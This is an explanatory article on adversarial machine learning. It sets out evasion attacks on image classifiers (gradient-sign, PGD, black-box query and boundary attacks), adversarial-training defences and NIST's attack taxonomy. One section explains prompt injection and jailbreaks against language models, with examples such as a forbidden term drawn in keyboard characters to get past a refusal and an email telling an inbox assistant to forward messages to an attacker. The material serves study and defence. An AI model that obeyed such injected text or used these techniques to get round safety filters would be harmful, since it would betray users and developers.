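# Adversarial Examples and Evasion Attacks: Generative AI Compared with Traditional Classifiers

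## What adversarial examples and evasion attacks are

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning model err or give an output the attacker chose. An evasion attack uses such inputs against a model that is already trained and running, without changing the model itself. Spammers carry out an evasion attack when they reword a message until a filter lets it through. In the best-known laboratory case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to see.

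Researchers call the wider field adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces evasion back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004, two groups showed that adversarial examples existed for the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found an effective general method for making them, which also worked on neural networks. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples".

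### How a classifier reaches a label

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. The input arrives as a list of numbers, written x: the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, the count of each word in an email, the size and timing of packets in a network connection. From these numbers the classifier computes a raw score z for every label. Most neural classifiers then turn the raw scores into confidence scores, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, with a formula known as the softmax:

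p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier converts raw scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox" into confidence scores of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. It then outputs the label with the highest score, here "cat". The 0.66 reflects how far "cat" outscores the other labels, and it may not match how often the classifier is right.

If every possible input is a point in a space with one dimension per number, the classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where the two highest-scoring labels tie. A convenient way to describe an input's position is its margin, the score of the correct label y minus the best score among the wrong ones:

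g(x) = z_y(x) − max_{i≠y} z_i(x)

The margin is positive where the classifier is right, zero on the boundary and negative where the classifier is wrong. In the example above, if the picture shows a cat, the margin is 1.0. For a linear classifier with two labels, the margin g(x) has the form w·x + b and the boundary is flat. The shortest distance to the boundary is |g(x)| divided by the length of w. A deep neural network's boundary curves in many dimensions, and there is no such formula for the distance to it, so an attacker has to search for a nearby point on the other side.

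### The formal definition

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x. An adversarial example is then an input

x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

for which the label has changed. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do: f(x') ≠ y. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a label t in advance and needs f(x') = t, which is usually harder. The change δ is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

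The double bars stand for a measure of size, and the choice of measure determines which changes a budget allows. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, and ℓ0 counts how many numbers have changed. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to 8 steps, while an ℓ0 budget of 8 allows changes of any size to only eight numbers.

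In 2013, Szegedy's group looked for the smallest δ that would produce a chosen label. Biggio's group, working with classifiers that separated malicious from benign inputs, looked for examples that the classifier would get wrong with the highest confidence. A confident error is more useful to an attacker who does not know the target exactly, because the example can still fool the real classifier if it differs slightly from the attacker's model of it.

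Using a budget assumes that the correct label of x' is still y. This is plausible for photographs when ε is small, because a person sees the same thing in both pictures. It is harder to justify for text, because words are discrete, so no change is infinitely small, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For network traffic and program files, changing the numbers a detector computes (feature space) is useless unless some working traffic or file (problem space) produces the changed numbers.

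Attackers outside the laboratory often carry out evasion attacks without computing a perturbation or measuring its size, ε. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by running an optimisation. The face-recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in the second half of 2020.

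### Poisoning and model extraction

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training data, or changes the model's parameters directly, so that the model learns the wrong thing. Around 2016, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to corrupt its spam classifier so that later malicious messages would pass. Poisoning can make a filter misclassify even undisguised messages, whereas evasion affects only the disguised ones. This is one reason a filter's operator may not notice evasion. In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts at both stages, planting a trigger pattern during training and later presenting inputs that contain it.

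In model extraction, the attacker queries a model and uses the answers to learn its parameters or build a copy. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a privacy attack because the model itself is the secret. They cite results that exact extraction is impossible and that even recovering a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive in general, but an approximate copy is often enough for an attacker. Extraction is often a step towards evasion, since the attacker can study the copy freely.

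### Four levels of access

How an attacker finds δ depends on how much of the margin g is visible.

A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute the gradient of g, which gives the direction in which to change all the input numbers at once to reduce the margin fastest. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial system, but researchers assume it so they can test a model or a defence against the worst case.

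A score-based attacker sends queries and sees the scores that come back. Confidence scores are enough to recover the margin, because the difference between the logarithms of two softmax scores equals the difference between the raw scores. The slope is missing, but the attacker can estimate it by moving one input number up and down by a small step h and comparing the results:

∂g/∂x_i ≈ [g(x + h·e_i) − g(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

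Here e_i denotes a change to the i-th number alone. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so a single complete estimate takes 301,056 queries. Practical methods probe far fewer directions, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

A decision-based attacker sees only the final label, that is, whether the margin is positive or negative. One approach starts with an input that already gets the wrong label and searches the line between it and the original for the point where the label changes. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate that point to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker then moves along the decision boundary, looking for a point closer to the original. The Boundary Attack, the first method of this kind, used random steps. The later HopSkipJumpAttack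 needs fewer queries because it estimates the boundary's direction better.

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses white-box methods to create an adversarial example on a surrogate model, then uses it on the target. Some attackers train the surrogate on the target's own answers. Others assemble several models for the same task and don't query the target until the attack itself. Transfer is both a method of attack and a level of access, and it is easy to combine with queries. It works to the extent that models trained for the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries. Vassilev and colleagues cite the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as two factors that affect the result.

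The term "gray-box" covers the many cases in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the target system. In security applications, the attacker is often assumed to know which features a detector computes but not its parameters.

### How a language model produces text

A generative model produces open-ended content such as text or images. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

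p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

This is the classifier's softmax with a temperature T added. The system draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position. With the raw scores from the earlier example and T = 1, the top token has a probability of 0.66. Lowering T to 0.5 raises this to 0.86, and as T approaches zero the system picks the top token almost every time. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

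Each step is therefore a classification over the vocabulary, and part of the older attack theory carries over. An attacker with white-box access can search for a prompt that raises the log-probability of a chosen answer, although tokens are discrete, so the search cannot move continuously along a gradient as it can with pixels. Vassilev and colleagues note that query access to generative models varies with how much users can control generation, such as by setting the temperature, and with whether the service returns information such as log-probabilities or several alternative answers. An attacker who receives log-probabilities is in roughly the position of a score-based attacker on a classifier, while one who receives only text is closer to the decision-based case.

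Because language models sample their outputs, an attack on one has a probability of success, unlike an attack on an ordinary classifier. The same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so an attack success rate means little without knowing how many attempts the attacker had.

### What counts as an error

Each test input to a classifier has a correct label, and any other label is an error. People may disagree about how to label a blurred photograph, but once they settle on a label, a program can count the errors.

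There is no such list of right answers for a request to summarise a report or write a letter, because thousands of texts would be acceptable and many more would be partly acceptable. Researchers therefore have to choose another test of whether an attack succeeded. They can check whether the output contains an exact string that the attacker specified, which is precise but narrow. They can check whether the answer begins with words of agreement, a common objective in automated attacks, but a model can begin that way and then supply nothing useful. They can also have a human or a second model judge the output. A judge model is a classifier with its own error rate, and a lenient one will count more attacks as successful than a strict one would on the same outputs.

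An attack can also succeed when the output is correct. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and an attacker who gets an accurate answer to one of them has made the model break its developer's rule. Vassilev and colleagues put this goal in a separate category, which they call misuse enablement.

The perturbation budget also loses much of its meaning here, because a person who types a prompt from scratch has no original x to stay close to. The classifier's definition still fits some cases. In one, researchers drew a forbidden term as a picture made of keyboard characters, and a chatbot that had refused the plain word gave the harmful information. This fits the definition because the two prompts meant the same thing and should have been treated the same way. More often, the attacker can write anything, limited only by the length of the prompt and any filters the provider has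 installed.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction when it should treat it as data. This works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document under discussion reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel to mark which parts have authority. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases in which text entered as data runs as a command.

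In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and writes text meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a document, web page or file that the model processes for someone else. For example, an email may tell the assistant that reads the inbox to forward certain messages to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need access to the application, only to something it will read, and the victim is often the user. The related term "jailbreak" covers any direct prompting attack that gets around restrictions on a model's output, whether or not it involves confusing data with instructions.

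Conventional classifiers have no real counterpart to this. Adding a word to an email shifts a spam filter's score, but the filter cannot follow instructions in the email.

### Generator and detector

An attacker can target a generative model used as a generator or as a detector. A generator writes text or, in an AI agent, takes actions with tools such as a browser or an email account, and the attacker tries to make it produce an output or take an action the attacker wants. A detector classifies an input, for example as "malicious" or "benign", and the attacker tries to make it choose the wrong label.

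| System | Output | A successful attack | What the attacker may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier | One of a fixed set of labels | A wrong label, or a chosen one | Scores, or the label alone |
| Language model as detector | A verdict from a fixed set, written as text | A wrong verdict | The verdict, perhaps with reasons or log-probabilities |
| Language model as generator | Open-ended text or actions | The attacker's chosen output, by a test the study has to define | The text or action, perhaps with log-probabilities |

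Generative AI can be compared directly with traditional classifiers only when a language model is used as a detector. Each input then has a correct answer, so an experimenter can give the same altered file or traffic record to a language model and a conventional classifier and count the wrong verdicts of each. Success rates against generators do not measure wrong verdicts. If one study reports that 60% of attacks extracted forbidden text from a chatbot, and another that a classifier mislabeled 60% of altered images, it does not follow that the two systems are equally weak.

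Language models are already used as detectors. Vassilev and colleagues mention their use for predictive tasks such as sentiment analysis, and in filters that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. These filters can also be attacked, and they may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. An attacker can disguise the evidence, as with any classifier, or include text addressed to the language model doing the detection in the hope of influencing its verdict.

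### How NIST divides the attacks

NIST's final March 2025 edition, AI 100-2 E2025, sorts attacks first by type of system, predictive or generative, and then by the attacker's goal. Three goals are common to both types. Availability attacks disrupt a service for its other users, integrity attacks make the system work against its intended purpose, and privacy attacks extract confidential information about data or the model. The report lists a fourth goal, misuse, only for generative systems. Supply-chain attacks, such as those using a tampered model from an outside supplier, have their own heading under both types.

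The index lists evasion only under predictive AI, as an integrity violation, with a separate entry for black-box evasion. Under generative AI, prompt injection covers many of the corresponding attacks and is listed under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Evasion requires control over the input or query access, whereas indirect prompt injection requires what the taxonomy calls resource control, the ability to change a document or page that the model will read. In June 2025, NIST recorded an error on the index's first page, but the chapters follow the same division.

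A language model used as a malware detector fits this scheme awkwardly. If it misclassifies a disguised file, the result is evasion. If the disguise is a sentence addressed to the model, the method is indirect prompt injection. The taxonomy notes that generative models do predictive work, but its index has no category for this combination.

NIST added the index in 2025, when it also restructured the section on generative AI in its January 2024 guidelines. The 2025 edition had only a short passage on agents, which described security research on them as still in its early stages. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, which is open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and adds an index for them alongside a general one. "SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST's new name for AI in general,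 which a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The draft, titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), builds on the AI 100-2 series and keeps its classification by learning method, stage of attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

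## Image classifiers attacked with full access to the model

In 2013, Szegedy's group found that a faint, carefully computed change to a photograph could arbitrarily alter an object classifier's prediction. They had expected a good classifier to ignore such changes, which cannot turn one object into another. They had white-box access and computed each change with a general-purpose optimisation method, which was reliable but slow. They also found that the same altered picture often fooled classifiers with a different design or different training images, a result that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) single out as especially puzzling in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

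Biggio's group worked on computer security, where people who write spam and malware want classifiers to misclassify it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) described an attack that follows the gradient of the classifier's score, which is positive for malicious inputs. The attacker repeatedly changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step takes the input too far from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the allowed region.

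They first showed this on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A linear classifier trained on 100 images misclassified an altered 3 as a 7, although it looked only faintly like a 7. They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that count keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can rarely remove them without breaking the file, so the attack only added keywords. After 5 to 10 additions, a linear detector missed almost every malicious file.

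Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but only because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped where it began. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the input towards known legitimate files, which allowed the search to proceed. Designers of defences later repeated the mistake of treating a failed gradient search as evidence of robustness.

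### The fast gradient sign step

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, L, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label little confidence. An attacker can do the reverse, keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting the input to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed doing this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

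Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign at each pixel indicates whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss, and the attacker changes the pixel by the full budget ε in that direction. If the loss rose at a constant slope, no other change within the same ℓ∞ budget would raise it more. The attacker needs only one gradient, which takes little compute to calculate with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks.

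The panda example comes from this paper. GoogLeNet, a neural network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, labelled the original picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step of the attack with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. In GoogLeNet's internal units, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, about one level on the brightness scale of 0 to 255.

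Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates over whole test sets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they used ε = 0.25. This is a large change, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them easily. A simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout neural network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

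### Why small changes add up

A linear model for greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel. In this example, each weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. The model's score for one picture is +1, which the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−score)) converts to a confidence of 73%.

The attacker now moves every input by 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 moves together lower it by 2.0. The score falls from +1 to −1 and the confidence from 73% to 27%, so the model's answer changes.

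In general, the shift is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the same attack would lower the score by 0.02 and leave the confidence at about 73%.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If the attacker chose the direction for each input at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.02, a hundredth of the worst case. This is why a classifier can tolerate ordinary noise and still fail against a computed change of the same size. Training on noise doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise added, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples.

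### Projected gradient descent

A deep network is not linear, so its gradient changes as the input moves. A single large step relies on the slope at the starting point and can miss better directions further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, computes a new gradient at each one and pulls the result back inside the budget:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π returns the input to the allowed range after each step. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8, a pixel that started at brightness 100 may move between 92 and 108, so if a step takes it to 109, the projection sets it back to 108. The attacker increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, so the method is called projected gradient descent. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the chosen label.

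Researchers cannot easily tell how close PGD comes to the worst input within the budget, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at widely separated points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks could exist. The conjecture gave researchers a standard attack to test against.

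### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas researchers had at first blamed extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so the arithmetic of the 10,000-input model applies to them approximately. This explains why one step along the gradient is often enough and why simple linear classifiers are vulnerable too. It also suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space, since any large enough change in roughly the right direction will work.

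The same argument could explain transfer. If networks trained for one task all resemble the linear classifier that the data would produce, they should share its errors. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by generating adversarial digits with a maxout network and running a softmax classifier on them. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear, matched the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. Even 54.3% is far above chance, since there are nine possible wrong digits, and Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity did not explain all of the shared mistakes.

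They also ruled out two other explanations. An ensemble of twelve networks still got 91.1% of adversarial digits wrong, so the errors were not just quirks of individual networks that would average out. A generative model of the time, used as a classifier, got 0.88% of ordinary digits wrong but 97.5% of adversarial ones. They concluded that training a model to learn what real inputs look like was not enough in itself to make it resist altered ones, though other kinds of generative training might still help.

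The linear account explains larger perturbations less well. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the initial gradient, and perturbations matched the gradient's direction less closely as they grew. The linear account also does little to explain why training puts weight on patterns that mean nothing to people.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for that answer in the data. They claim that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that people do not see. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over other patterns that predict equally well.

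In their definitions, a feature f is any number computed from the input, scaled to have an average of zero, and the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E is the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst allowed change:

E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

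A feature that is useful but not robustly useful helps on ordinary inputs, and an attacker can turn it against the classifier.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They took each training image, such as a dog, and picked another label at random, such as "cat". They then altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, and stored it with that label. To a person, the resulting training set looks completely mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained only on this set had good accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled test photographs. The new classifier could not have learned to recognise real cats from the perturbations if they had been meaningless noise.

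In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a classifier already trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they rebuilt the images using an ordinary classifier's features instead, the newly trained classifier had good accuracy on unaltered images but almost no robustness. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

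The explanation from Ilyas and colleagues accounts for transfer more directly than linearity does, since two models trained for the same task will learn similar hidden patterns. The two explanations are compatible, because linearity describes how tiny changes add up to a large one, while Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns those changes manipulate and why the model uses them.

Ilyas and colleagues note that their account does not cover every adversarial example, citing Nakkiran, who constructed some that do not exploit useful features. They also concede that their formal definition of non-robust features is looser than the intuitive idea, because a useful feature could meet it just by combining a robust feature with a useless one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, a 2023 reply, disputes whether non-robust features should be called useful.

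### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. The developer attacks the model during training and trains it to give the altered inputs their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to clean digits and to digits altered with the fast gradient sign method, regenerating the altered digits as the model changed. The error rate on such adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the model's average confidence in the examples it misclassified was still 81.4%.

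Those figures come from an attack with a single step, and a model that resists one step may not resist many. Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's aim as a contest with the strongest attack the budget allows:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker finds the change δ that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the defender chooses parameters θ that keep that maximum loss low. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then updates the parameters using the altered images. This takes a lot of computation, because every training step includes a multi-step attack.

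If the worst loss within the budget is small for an input, no allowed change to that input can fool the model. PGD only approximates the worst loss, so adversarial training provides evidence of robustness rather than proof. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need to be considerably larger than networks that only classify clean images, because the decision boundary has to bend around a region of altered inputs for each image.

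Under the strongest attacks tested, the networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Under the weaker transfer attacks, they kept 64% on CIFAR-10.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences had better reported figures but later failed. Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, on networks with or without distillation.

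In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. Biggio and colleagues had already met this problem in their neural networks, whose scores were flat.

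Athalye and colleagues adapted their attack to each way of hiding the gradient:

- Some defences cleaned the image first with an operation that has no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can run the operation as usual and pretend, when computing the gradient, that it changed nothing.
- Others altered the image or the network at random, so that the gradient differed each time. The attacker averages it over many random draws.
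- A third kind put the image through a long loop of calculations, in which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in new variables, chosen so that the loop no longer affects the input.

The attacks in "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" overcame six of the seven defences that hid their gradients completely and one partially, within the perturbation budget that each paper had set. Without any adversarial training that the designers had added, accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the defences. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy. The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with its original claim, and the other kept 15% under a budget half as large.

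The designers had usually tested against the attacks available to them, but a real attacker can study the defence first and needs only one method that works, while the defender has to show that none does. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that a test has measured a hidden gradient rather than robustness. These include a single-step attack doing better than an iterative one, and an attacker without access to the gradient doing better than one with it. Another is that the attack fails even with an unlimited budget, since an attacker who can change the image completely should always succeed.

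Adversarial training has limits too. Athalye and colleagues note that others had found it difficult to apply to a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now tests defences uniformly using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four methods that includes two improved versions of PGD and one method that needs no gradients. On CIFAR-10, it mainly uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 8 brightness steps. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack.

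| Classifier | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no defence | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Trained with additional unlabelled images | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Trained with 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Trained with 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model still ranked first in an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. Robust accuracy on the leaderboard rose by almost 30 percentage points in six years, mostly through larger networks and more training images, but the newest entries date from 2024.

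Fixed tests can still overrate a defence. One 2024 entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place. Its score fell to 73.10% when evaluators used an attack adapted to the defence's design, with Athalye and colleagues' method for unusable gradients. A lower-ranked defence fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when the attacker also transferred examples from the model the defence was based on.

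The best model has almost the same clean accuracy as the undefended network, 93.68% against 94.78%. This comparison makes the defence look better than it is, because the undefended network is much smaller and had no synthetic training images. *VanillaBench* (2026) therefore compares robust models with ordinary classifiers' results on public leaderboards. The best model loses much more accuracy under attack, falling from 93.68% to 73.71%, so an attacker with full access can make it fail on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right.

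RobustBench does not include human results. The use of a perturbation budget assumes that people would give every altered image its original label. If so, their accuracy would not fall, whereas the best classifier's falls by 20 points. But people may choose a different label for some altered images. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) reports that images optimised to fool several models at once sometimes look more meaningful to people than images optimised against one.

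## A commercial image-labelling service attacked through its answers

Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, returns a list of labels with a confidence score for each. It reveals nothing else about its model, so an outsider cannot compute a gradient. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked the service using only these labels and scores. They chose "dog" as the target label for a photograph of skiers, which the service had labelled "skiing" and "ski". The service labelled their altered version "dog" with a score of 91%, although it still looks like skiers to a person and no pixel had changed by more than a tenth of the brightness range.

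A transfer attack would have needed no queries, but such attacks are unreliable when the attacker wants a specific label. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai, another commercial image service, in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred.

Google Cloud Vision was also harder to attack than a laboratory model. Google had not published the full set of labels, the number of labels returned varied from picture to picture, and the scores did not add up to 1. Ilyas and colleagues show one successful picture and don't say how many queries it took, so their attack on Google shows that the method can work on a commercial system but not how often it works. They took their measurements on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 78% accuracy, after restricting its answers in similar ways.

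### How scores reveal a gradient

Suppose a detector scores an input 0.90 malicious. The attacker raises the first feature by 0.01 and the score falls to 0.88, a slope of (0.88 − 0.90) / 0.01 = −2. Raising the second feature by 0.01 instead gives 0.905, a slope of +0.5. The attacker should therefore raise the first feature and lower the second. If each moves by 0.05, the score should fall to about

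0.90 − 2 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.775

The slopes change as the input moves, so the attacker measures them again and repeats the step. If the slopes stayed constant, moving each feature by 0.16 would lower the score to 0.50.

Three queries were enough because this detector has only two features. An Inception v3 picture consists of 268,203 numbers, and probing them one at a time would take 536,406 queries per gradient. Ilyas and colleagues instead used natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that changes all the numbers at once in a random direction. The attacker sends a pair of probes, one a short way along the direction and one the same distance the opposite way, and repeats this with other directions:

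ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σ_i [P(y | x + σu_i) − P(y | x − σu_i)]·u_i

P(y | x) is the score of label y for input x, u_i is the i-th random direction, σ sets the size of the probes, and n is the number of pairs. The bracket measures how much the score changes along u_i. The average weights each direction by this change, so directions in which the score rises steeply get large positive weights, those in which it falls get negative weights, and those that make no difference get zero weight.

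For the two-feature detector, the average points the right way. In the direction (1, −1), which raises the first feature and lowers the second, a pair of probes of size 0.01 scores 0.875 and 0.925, so the slope is −2.5 and the contribution is −2.5 × (1, −1) = (−2.5, +2.5). In the direction (1, 1), the pair scores 0.885 and 0.915, so the slope is −1.5 and the contribution is (−1.5, −1.5). The average of the two contributions is (−2, +0.5), which matches the slopes found before.

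With two features, the pairs have no advantage because they take four queries instead of three. With an image of 268,203 numbers, the attacker can stop long before covering every direction. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 probes for each estimate, which captures only a small part of the true gradient. But random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each pair adds new information, and PGD only needs a step that raises the wanted score overall. They ran PGD with the estimate in place of the computed gradient. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps of 50 queries, whereas earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers had needed on the order of millions.

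### Partial scores and labels alone

Google's list of labels for the skier photograph did not include "dog", so there was no dog score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues instead started from a photograph of a dog. They blended in the skiers a little at a time, going only as far as "dog" stayed on the list, and used NES after each blend to raise the dog score again. They continued until the picture differed from the skier photograph by no more than the budget allowed.

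If a service returns only labels, the attacker can no longer measure slopes directly. In the two-feature example, the scores 0.90, 0.88 and 0.905 all produce the answer "malicious", so the attacker can't tell which way to move. Ilyas and colleagues got round this by estimating a score from repeated labels. They added slight random noise to a picture many times and counted how many of the noisy copies kept the wanted label. If 45 out of 50 copies are labelled "dog", the picture is probably deeper inside the dog region than one for which only 30 are. NES can use this count as a score, but each score then takes 50 queries instead of one, and a gradient estimate from 50 scores takes 2,500.

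They measured how many queries each of the three attacks needed against Inception v3. They chose the target label at random and set an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, so no pixel value could change by more than about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. They used 1,000 pictures for each attack that relied on scores and 100 for the attack that used only labels. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the altered picture the target label.

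| What the attacker sees | Attack success rate | Median queries | Relative to full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | 1 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 4.3 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | 234 |

Withholding every score meant the attack needed 234 times as many queries, but it still succeeded nine times out of ten. Hiding all the scores except the top one multiplied the number of queries by about 4, and hiding that one too multiplied it by another 54. A service that returns only one label but still shows its score therefore gains little protection.

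### Finding the boundary by halving

Counting noisy copies wastes labels. A label is uninformative when all nearby inputs get the same one, but near the decision boundary a tiny change can flip it, so an attacker who reaches the boundary can again learn about the model's slopes from labels.

Suppose the attacker has a malicious input and a benign one, and the boundary lies 30% of the way from the first to the second. The detector labels the midpoint benign, so the boundary is in the first half. It labels the 25% point malicious and the 37.5% point benign, so the boundary is between those two points. After ten answers, the remaining stretch is 1/1024 of the original distance. If the slopes at the boundary are still −2 and +0.5, raising the first feature slightly gives "benign" and raising the second slightly gives "malicious", so the attacker learns the sign of each slope. The same probes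 would not reveal the signs at a score of 0.90.

The point on this line may still be far from the malicious input, and an attacker usually wants the smallest change that works. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which reduces this distance in random steps, starting from a picture such as random noise. In each round, the attacker takes a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the malicious input the same, and then a small step towards that input. If the label becomes correct again, the attacker discards the move. The attacker can also use the sideways steps to judge the boundary's shape. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of these steps should keep the wrong label, so a much lower share means that the steps are too long.

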